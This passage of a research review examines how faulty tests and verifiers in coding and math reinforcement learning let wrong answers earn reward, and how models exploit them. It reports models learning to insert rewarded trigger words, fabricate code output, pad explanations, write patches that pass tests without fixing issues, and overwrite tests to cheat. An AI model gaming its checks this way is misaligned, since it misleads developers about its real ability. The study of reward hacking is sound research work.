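The extra tests made no detectable difference to scores, which changed by −0.1 points on one benchmark and +1.1 on the other. False positives could still be harmful, because the extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught only about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. Training with the extra tests also barely improved the model's pass rate on them. In the two runs where the researchers could measure this, the rate was only 0.4 and 1.8 points higher than that of a model trained without them. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that wrote fewer of them might not score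 higher.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did find a gain from stronger tests. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 tasks whose original tests accepted a wrong patch, once with those tests and once with stronger ones. The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps with the stronger tests, but never scored above 55.5% in the first 350 steps with the original ones. Each result comes from a single run. A larger effect than in the other experiment is plausible, though, because every task here received stronger tests, compared with about a quarter of the tasks there.

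### Patches that had already trained a model

Zhang and colleagues tested patches by a model they were about to train. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches that had already been used for training. The SWE-smith team had trained a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, on 5,016 records of an agent's work and then released the records. They had kept each record because its final patch passed the tests.

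Rajan extracted the patches and set aside those identical to the reference fix. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 projects. For each patch, a model wrote a script that ran the changed code on several inputs and marked which inputs the issue describes. Rajan ran each script on the patch and on the reference fix, and got a clear result for 873 patches. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed every patch whose output differed from the reference fix's on an input the issue describes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same patches without seeing Opus's verdicts.

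| Result for 873 accepted patches | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| At least one of the two models judges it wrong | 92 | 10.5% |
| The first model judges it wrong | 60 | 6.9% |
| Both models judge it wrong | 56 | 6.4% |

The error rate for the same patches could therefore be put at 61% or 6%. The first model judged most of the 169 differences on cases from the issue to be harmless, such as a different order of results or a different random draw. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. Some of the patches judged wrong treated the tested case specially without solving the general problem. Others dropped a safeguard or made only part of the fix.

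Rajan applied the same method to two more training sets. In data from R2E-Gym, another collection of repair tasks, 16.7% of 485 patches differed from the reference fix on a case from the issue, and the first model judged 5.4% wrong. In a sample of 384 accepted patches from Open-SWE-Traces, which Nvidia released, the rate was 2.3%. These rates are probably underestimates, because a script that tries only a few inputs can miss a fault.

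### Searching for wrong patches on purpose

The wrong patches in accepted training data are only the ones models happened to write. To measure what the tests would allow, Rajan also asked a model to write patches that pass without properly fixing the issue. A task counted as vulnerable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input.

On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three attempts at the whole set. The tests were the same both times, so the rate depends on the model as well as the tests. Both models had seen the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and without them Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A model in training would not normally see the reference fix, so the lower figure is closer to training conditions.

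A stricter count includes only tasks where the patch goes wrong on a case the issue describes. By that count, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Without comparing passing patches to the reference fix, an auditor would have reported some correct patches as wrong. Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 tasks, but on three of them the only passing patches were the reference fix, apart from trivial details. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of its supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix. The shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct fix, or the model may be reproducing the fix from its training data.

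Rajan next had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject the wrong patches. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear pass or fail on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Adding any of those 65 to the verifier would have made it reject the reference fix, a false negative. The tests contained ordinary programming mistakes, such as importing from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of the function's intended behavior.

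An LLM judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. The judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it reported that a new test blocked a wrong patch and the report could be checked by running the tests. In the first version of the procedure, which didn't run new tests on the reference fix, the judge reported seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. In later work, Rajan ran every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

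### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Benchmarks and training collections take their tests from the same kinds of pull request, but people have reviewed the benchmarks much more closely. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and unclear issues. In February 2026 it published a new audit of 138 of those tasks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one.

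They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task involves making a diagram tool read type hints in Python code, and its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

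OpenAI also found that several leading models could reproduce parts of the reference fixes or the issues from memory. Models trained on a problem were more likely to pass, because they had information about its unstated requirements. The company therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed every flagged task independently and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

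Some of these faults make correct patches fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space when the hidden test expected two. Other faults let incomplete patches pass. The engineers chose this second kind as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised edition of the benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That figure is not a rate of wrong labels, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to the files that run the tests and read their results, and some of those changes prevented crashes or time-outs. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions omitted.

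Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable fix. The tests can still accept wrong fixes. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to search 100 of the revised tasks and, for 23 of them, found a wrong patch that passed the tests. Dan and colleagues' engineers did not write new tests, and generally removed a task if they noticed that its tests were too weak.

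### Why the rates differ

Before their training experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model check 17,861 tasks from three training collections. They rejected 52.5% because the tests didn't match the issue, including 30.0% whose tests gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. They kept another 6.9% but rewrote the issue to state what the tests require. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 patches by leading models that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task.

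| What the auditors counted | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a test that rejects a correct fix | 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks | 55% |
| Tasks with seriously faulty tests or descriptions | 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| Broken tasks of any kind | 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | about 30% |
| Tasks whose tests accept a plausible wrong patch | 17,861 tasks from three training collections | 30.0% |
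| Tasks where a search found a passing patch that differs from the reference | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 22.4% or 57.8% |
| Passing patches that violate a requirement | 4,487 patches by leading models | 34.4% |
| Passing patches with confirmed damage | 1,854 patches by a small model | 26.1% |
| Passing patches that a model judged wrong | 873 patches from SWE-smith's training data | 6.9% |

The first five rows count tasks and the last three count patches. A task is vulnerable if one wrong patch can pass, even if nobody submits it. Developers need the rate for patches to know how much of a finished dataset is wrong. The rate for tasks matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at each task and may eventually find a wrong patch that passes.

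The measured error rate depends heavily on which tasks are checked. OpenAI's 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests cause failures. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16.4% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. In SWE-Gym, 55% of the judged tasks reject a correct fix, compared with about 36% of tasks in the original training set, counting repairable tasks in both figures. The main reason for the difference is that never-solved tasks made up 54% of the pool, but the researchers limited them to 15% of the training set drawn from it.

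The share of wrong samples among those that pass also depends on the model that wrote them, and it is larger for weaker models. Zhang and colleagues' 26.1% comes from a 9-billion-parameter model. They counted each distinct patch once, so a correct patch the model wrote five times carried no more weight than a wrong one it wrote once.

The widest gap between estimates comes from how the audits define "wrong". Yao and colleagues and Rajan both audited passing patches on DeepSWE, a benchmark with specially written tests. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of them, while Rajan rejected 0.9% (12 of 1,344). Using scripts, Rajan had found that 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference fix on a requirement stated in the instructions, so the two audits probably started from similar evidence. Yao and colleagues rejected a patch if it failed one new test that the reference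 fix passed and that a reviewing model rated as a fair reading of the instructions. Rajan rejected a patch only if two models labeled it wrong and a stricter review confirmed it. The two samples also came from partly different models and tasks.

Neither rule is right for every purpose, because a programmer might still accept a patch that violates its instructions by mishandling one rare input. For a developer of training data, the strict rule gives a minimum for the number of flawed patches, and the looser rule is a better guide to how many have any flaw.

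A difference from the reference fix is especially weak evidence that a patch is wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced a tool that generates tests to expose such differences. Yao and colleagues note that reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect, and could not decide about most of the rest. In Rajan's SWE-smith sample, 530 patches differed from the reference on at least one input, and the first model classified 60 of them (11%) as wrong. Even for short exercises, the number of wrong labels found depends on the rules for judging them. In Zhang's MBPP study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of suspected false positives judged wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the written rules became more precise.

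The 6.9% figure understates how common unstated requirements are. Liu and colleagues checked whether the tests matched the issue before they checked whether the issue left anything out, and they rejected a task at its first failure, so a task with both faults never reached the second check. Their 52.5% also includes 4,028 tasks (22.6%) whose tests were too strict or checked something else. Adding the rewritten issues brings the share to about 30% of tasks, with faults of roughly the kind that Zhang and colleagues found in 55% of SWE-Gym.

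### How much rests on the judgment of models

All these audits run code, which can show that a particular patch fails a test or that two patches give different answers. Running the code can't determine whether the failed patch was a fair response to the issue, or whether the difference in answers matters. In most of the 2026 audits, a language model makes those judgments.

Rajan states that no person labeled any of the wrong patches in the training data. The two reviewing models agreed on 79% of the 169 patches that reached them, but both come from the same company as the model that wrote the scripts, so they may miss the same errors. Zhang and colleagues used models from two companies, but the only people who checked the models' verdicts were two of the researchers, and they checked only 105. OpenAI relied most on engineers, who found more broken tasks than its agents did, so the models'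 counts are not necessarily too high.

Some cases have no clear answer, and running more code can't settle them. In one SWE-Gym task, a user complains that a function adds an unwanted dimension to arrays containing a single number, and illustrates the cause with a plain integer. The hidden test checks both an array and an integer. One of the two auditing models rated a fix for arrays alone as sufficient because the user had complained only about arrays. The other rated it as incomplete, on the grounds that the integer example showed the real problem.

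Dan and colleagues tested repaired tasks without relying on a model's opinion. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the change was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This takes a lot of labor. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the last round of audits had flagged, about two hours per task. Zhang and colleagues' audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees.

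## What do wrong labels do to the model trained on them?

The damage that wrong labels do depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern the model can learn than on how many there are. A model can learn well from a verifier that accepts a quarter of all wrong responses, but it can also collapse when trained with one that accepts almost none at first.

### Random errors

The easiest verifier to analyse makes its mistakes at random. It accepts each correct response with probability τ and each wrong one with probability f, whatever the response contains. Take τ = 0.90 and f = 0.25. A correct response then scores 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.25. When GRPO turns the scores into advantages, subtracting the group's average leaves this gap of 0.65 unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ, rescales it. The average advantage of a correct response therefore exceeds that of a wrong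 one by

(τ − f) / σ = J / σ

where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Statisticians call it Youden's index. If half of the responses in a large group are correct, the average score is 0.575 and σ is about 0.49, so correct responses have an average advantage of +0.66 and wrong ones −0.66. A perfect verifier would give +1 and −1. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but only about two-thirds as hard.

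Rad and colleagues extend this to a whole training run. They treat each problem as a choice between a right and a wrong response, write w for the probability of the wrong one, and find that w changes at a rate proportional to

−(J / σ) · w²(1 − w)²

The last factor is positive unless w is exactly 0 or 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong responses. The size of J affects only the speed, so a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

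To test the prediction, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
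| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model learned almost nothing at J = 0 and lost nearly all its ability at J = −0.1. The formula divides J by σ, which may explain why the two rows with J = 0.3 differ. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 if the verifier's only errors are rejecting correct programs, and 0.44 if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. Learning therefore starts more slowly in the second case.

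The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version, and under that penalty the equations predict a final accuracy that depends on J. One study that Gupta and Joshi cover used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, and random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points.

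The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. In another study from their survey, researchers reversed every verdict on 40% of the questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the verdicts on only 30% of the questions, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

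### Errors that repeat

A test suite's errors are systematic. The faulty leap-year function passes its three tests every time, so it gets the same score in training as a correct function.

Suppose a model writes a correct leap-year function 40% of the time, the faulty one 15% of the time, and other wrong functions, which the tests reject, 45% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong functions, so f is 0.25 and J is 0.75. Training removes only the rejected functions, whereas it would gradually remove all the wrong ones if the errors were random and f stayed at 0.25. Once the rejected functions are gone, the tests accept every wrong function the model still writes, so f is 1 and J is 0. If the correct and faulty functions have grown in proportion, 73% of the model's functions are now correct and 27% are faulty, and all of them earn the full reward.

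A wrong reference solution does more harm, because the verifier then also rejects correct responses. For the historian who needs Julian leap years, Gregorian tests mislabel both leap-year functions, so J is negative for that task even if its average across the training set is high. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers the model itself had produced. Replacing 10% of the reference answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

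### Controlled experiments on arithmetic

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random verifier errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on some property of the response. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so the verifier's error rates can change during training.

One study trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Because a program can always compute the right answer to these sums, the researchers could deliberately add errors to the verifier and still measure each model's true accuracy.

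| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
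| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used the LaTeX marker, the models stopped using it and then learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A second verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, but much later than usual.

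This works only if the model can avoid the rejection. If a verifier rejects every answer in some area of mathematics, the model can't learn from problems in that area. Ordinary formatting errors can also lower the final result when training time is limited. In a study that Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained with a rule-based answer checker scored 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second verifier accepted correct answers that the checker had rejected.

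Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, f rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every response then earned a reward, the advantages shrank to zero, and learning stopped before the models had become accurate. Accepting the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models put it at the start of otherwise sensible solutions, and once every response passed, the rewards no longer favored correct arithmetic.

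The word "python" destroyed the models' ability because it came with Python code, which the models could not run. At the start of training, Qwen's ordinary responses passed about a fifth of the time, while those containing "python" always passed, so training favoured responses with code. The models then made up the code's output. In one example, a model gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

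J did not predict this collapse. The verifier accepted every correct answer throughout, so τ was 1 and J could never be negative. J started close to 1 because few wrong answers contained the word. The theory allows error rates to change over time, but it assumes that at any moment the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response. Here, that likelihood depended on whether the response contained the word.

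Another comparison supports this. The researchers changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those above the right answer, or only those below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, so J was higher at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

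### Which errors does a model exploit?

Egashira and colleagues did about 60 more training runs with OLMo to find out why some triggers ruin training and others are harmless. In each run, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular three-word phrase. The outcome depended on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average.

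| Phrase that always earns a reward | Share of responses before training | Accuracy of those responses | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Above average | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Above average | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Below average | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Below average | 2% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer. Other responses earned rewards by being correct, and "Let me verify" faded before the model came to rely on it. A developer can measure how common a trigger is and how strongly it is associated with wrong answers before training, but only if someone has already thought of that trigger.

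Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study mathematically when such errors grow. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and track the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Accepted errors reinforce themselves in proportion to that share. An update that moves the model away from rejected responses can also happen to favour accepted errors over correct responses, or the reverse. In simulations, the reward rose whether the share started at 10%, 30% or 50%. Accuracy also rose at 10%, but it rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

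They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

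Moya and colleagues prove that no method can detect incorrect responses that the check accepted from the training record of prompts, responses and verdicts without some further assumption or information about which responses are correct. This is because the verdicts and every update to the model would have been the same if every accepted response had been correct.

A developer can instead test the verifier on responses of known quality before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* with a 4-billion-parameter model that had to state whether a set of access-control rules allows a request and which facts about the request decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which facts matter and score each explanation.

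Training on that exact score raised the average quality of explanations from 0.73 to 0.87 on rules the model had not seen. The researchers then used a verifier that checked whether the listed facts were sufficient but ignored irrelevant additions. The model learned to pad its lists, in one case giving eight facts when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell to 0.67.

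When a verifier checked only the decision, 137 of 150 training steps carried no signal because nearly every response already had the right decision, and the explanations did not improve. Judging a derivation only by its final answer has the same problem, because the reward can't improve the steps once the model reliably gets the answer.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the type of failure, but they did not reliably predict how much quality a model would lose. The method also requires a true score for each test response, which few real tasks provide.

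### A test with the natural errors of MBPP

In these experiments, the researchers chose the verifier's errors. Zhang instead studied errors already present in MBPP, the collection of short Python exercises. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, using different tests for the reward in two sets of runs. In one set, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass about 105 extra tests per task instead. Both sets had five runs of 400 training steps and were otherwise the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 tasks outside the training set.

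The models trained with the extra tests did 0.20 percentage points better (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The whole interval is well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both versions improved on the original model by roughly two to three points, so the small gap does not mean that training failed in both cases.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, because they accepted programs that the extra tests would have rejected. The model trained with the original tests was about as good as the one trained with the extra tests, but a developer who judged progress by the reward would have overestimated it.

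Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 47.57% to be truly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. This analysis was exploratory, unlike the comparison of accuracy. The other programs failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect verifiers, and doesn't show how much better a model trained on perfect labels would have been.

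Zhang used a small audit before training to predict where the errors would fall. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share closely tracked the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the tasks identically). On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

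Two other small models gave similar results:

| Model | Rank correlation with the audit | Extra false positives on flagged tasks | Rewarded false positives judged truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.78% |

The errors probably did little harm because the models did not learn to produce more of them. For the first model, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made the same mistakes on most of the tasks Zhang checked. The wrong programs also did not converge on one trick, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs judged wrong were different.

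The model had chances to learn the errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, only false positives passed, so they received all the positive advantage. Zhang also trained the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth. That result is convincing for the DeepSeek model, but a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

The experiment covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and at most 800 steps, with the main comparison made at 400. Five runs per version are too few to rule out a true loss of up to 1.5 points. On held-out tasks that the audit flagged, the first model did 1.6 points worse when trained with the original tests, but the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better, so there is no clear sign of harm concentrated on those tasks.

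### Training on the samples that pass

Many developers simply discard the rejected samples and run supervised fine-tuning on the rest. The rejected samples then have no direct effect on the model, but discarding them changes which problems it is trained on.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on generated programs that had passed generated tests. Each training set contained 70,000 such programs and the same amount of public code, so the comparisons reflect which samples were chosen, not how many. The scores are averages over six code benchmarks and three training runs.

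Requiring a program to pass two tests instead of one raised the average score by about 3 percentage points. Requiring three or four lowered it again. The researchers had another model rate the difficulty of the problems and found that the stricter filters removed more of the hard ones. Harder problems leave more room for mistakes in both the program and the tests, and a mistake in either can remove the sample.

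Losing those hard problems lowers the model's scores. In a separate comparison, a model trained on 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones scored 6 points higher than one trained on the reverse proportions. The programs in both training sets had to pass only 60% of their tests.

Relaxing the threshold also helped in most programming languages, where the best models were trained on programs that had passed at least 60–80% of their tests, rather than only on those that had passed every test. But the benefit depended on the quality of the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% raised the score by about one point when the tests targeted unusual inputs, but reduced it by half a point when the tests were basic. These differences are small, but the pattern makes sense. A program that fails one of many demanding tests may be nearly right, or the test itself may be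 wrong, whereas failing a basic test more likely means a serious fault.

A human review suggests that strict filters reject a lot of good code. Programmers examined the basic tests for 300 Python samples and judged 21% of the test suites correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Relaxing the threshold therefore keeps more correct programs as well as more wrong ones.

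The labels still carried useful information. For each of about 41,000 problems, the researchers collected one program labelled as passing and one labelled as failing. The programs labelled as passing passed 85% of their tests on average, and those labelled as failing passed 5%. Training on the passing programs gave scores 3 points higher than training on the failing ones. That is a modest gain for such a large difference in pass rates, perhaps because even a failing program can demonstrate syntax, common methods and a sensible approach.

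Filtering does not always help. Guha and colleagues (2025), cited by Gureja and colleagues, compared training sets filtered by generated tests with unfiltered ones and found no improvement. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports better results from a filter that used the established tests of three benchmarks, including the extended tests where these existed. Filtering made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt on all three benchmarks, but made little difference to their chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. The quality of the tests may explain the different outcomes, although the models and data also differed.

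### Error pattern, scale and training method

The arithmetic experiments and the MBPP experiment appear to disagree about false positives because their errors have different patterns. The word "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so a model that learned to use it once could use it everywhere. The faulty leap-year function earns a reward only on the leap-year task, so learning to write it does not help the model on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Scattered wrong reference answers are also hard to exploit, which may be why small models still improved on the quantum field theory problems.

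The number of affected tasks may also matter. The audit flagged 77 of the 250 MBPP training tasks. Liu and colleagues found a benefit from stronger tests for software repair, but every one of their training tasks had a test suite that accepted a wrong patch. Some bad habits in software repair, such as fixing only the case that the issue mentions, could also earn rewards on many tasks. On SWE-Gym, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues improved a model by replacing faulty tasks but saw no clear gain from extra tests that covered only some of the tasks.

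Larger models are not necessarily safer. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and again saw delay, plateau and collapse. A more capable model may also find errors in the checks that a small one would miss. When Rajan deliberately searched for wrong patches that pass, the newer model found them on more than twice as many tasks as the older one. The small effect in the MBPP experiment therefore may not hold for a frontier model trained for much longer. There is also little evidence about other models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train one with more than 32 billion parameters.

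Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on the training method. In supervised training on a fixed dataset, a false positive adds one bad example, and the model can't make it more common by repeating it. A false negative removes an example, and if the missing examples are mostly hard problems, the whole dataset becomes easier. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the next batch of samples, so an error that the tests accept can become more frequent with every step. A developer can therefore be more lenient when filtering a fixed dataset than when using the same tests as a reward.

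The distinction is less clear when reinforcement learning follows imitation, as it often does. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which cheated, and then went through reinforcement learning in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance stopped improving but did not collapse. The comparison is weak with so few models, but it suggests that a small share of bad samples can matter more when later training rewards cheating.

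## How can the checks be strengthened, and does formal proof close the gap?

Developers can catch more wrong samples by aiming tests at likely mistakes, trying out the verifier before training, or comparing several programs written for the same task. They can also replace tests with a mathematical proof, which covers every input instead of a few. But someone still has to state what the program should do, or which physical laws and conditions apply, and that statement can be wrong.

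### Tests aimed at faulty programs

A test is useful only if some wrong program fails it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, apply this principle to competition problems with a method called RobustTests. A language model writes faulty programs for each problem, and the researchers keep those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others. They show these programs to a model and ask for new tests that at least one of them fails. A separate program rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. The expected outputs come from the reference solution, which avoids the problem in Rajan's audit, where most of the new tests failed on the reference fix. Finally, the researchers group the tests by which faulty programs fail them and select from every group, so that the suite doesn't repeatedly check for the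 same mistake.

The researchers trained the model Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with roughly 40 tests each. It scored 65.4% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, after training with the original tests and 67.8% after training with the new ones. Giving partial credit to programs that passed only some tests raised the score to 68.4%.

Partial credit helps because some of the new tests are wrong. The program that screens inputs rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but manual inspection showed that about 10% of those it accepted were still invalid. If each accepted test independently had a 10% chance of being invalid, only 1.5% of 40-test suites would be free of invalid tests. Training still improved the model, so probably either the invalid tests cluster in certain problems or correct programs often match the reference even on invalid inputs.

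When selecting faulty programs, the researchers drop any that pass all the existing tests, because they assume these are correct. The faulty leap-year function passes its three tests, so it would never enter the pool, and no new test would target it. A test aimed at another mistake could still catch it by chance. The method also works only for tasks that have a reference solution.

### Tests built from a problem's stated limits

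In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues start from the limits that a problem places on its input. One example puzzle has a row of up to 50 boxes, each holding 1 to 50 candies in one of three colours. A language model turns these limits into a program that recognises valid inputs, then writes a second program that generates ordinary, extreme and complicated inputs. One extreme input has 50 boxes, each holding one green candy. The reference solution again supplies the expected outputs. Very large inputs also catch programs that give the right answer too slowly.

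With the best model, the method produced usable tests for 95% of the problems, and those tests caught 93% of a set of wrong programs. The wrong programs came from models of different sizes imitating programmers of different skill, so the 93% may not hold for the mistakes of a model in training. Adding the tests to datasets that had too few raised the trained models' scores by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points.

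However, input limits don't show where a program's behaviour should change. If the leap-year task accepts years from 1583 to 9999, the faulty function gives the right answer at both limits.

### Probing the verifier before training

Developers can also test the verifier itself. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, starts from tasks with known answers and generates responses in ways that determine their correct labels. Some are right but unusually formatted, while others are malformed or slightly wrong. A loose checker and a strict one grade every response. If the loose checker accepts a wrong response that the strict one rejects, the developer knows which rule to tighten.

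A mathematics checker with deliberately planted faults accepted 83% of the wrong responses, and its strict counterpart accepted none. Ray also tested existing software and found that Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 were of one kind, and a developer with looser rules about how to present an answer might not call them wrong. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. That did no harm in this test, but the strict checker would miss correct answers if a model wrote them in a format it couldn't parse.

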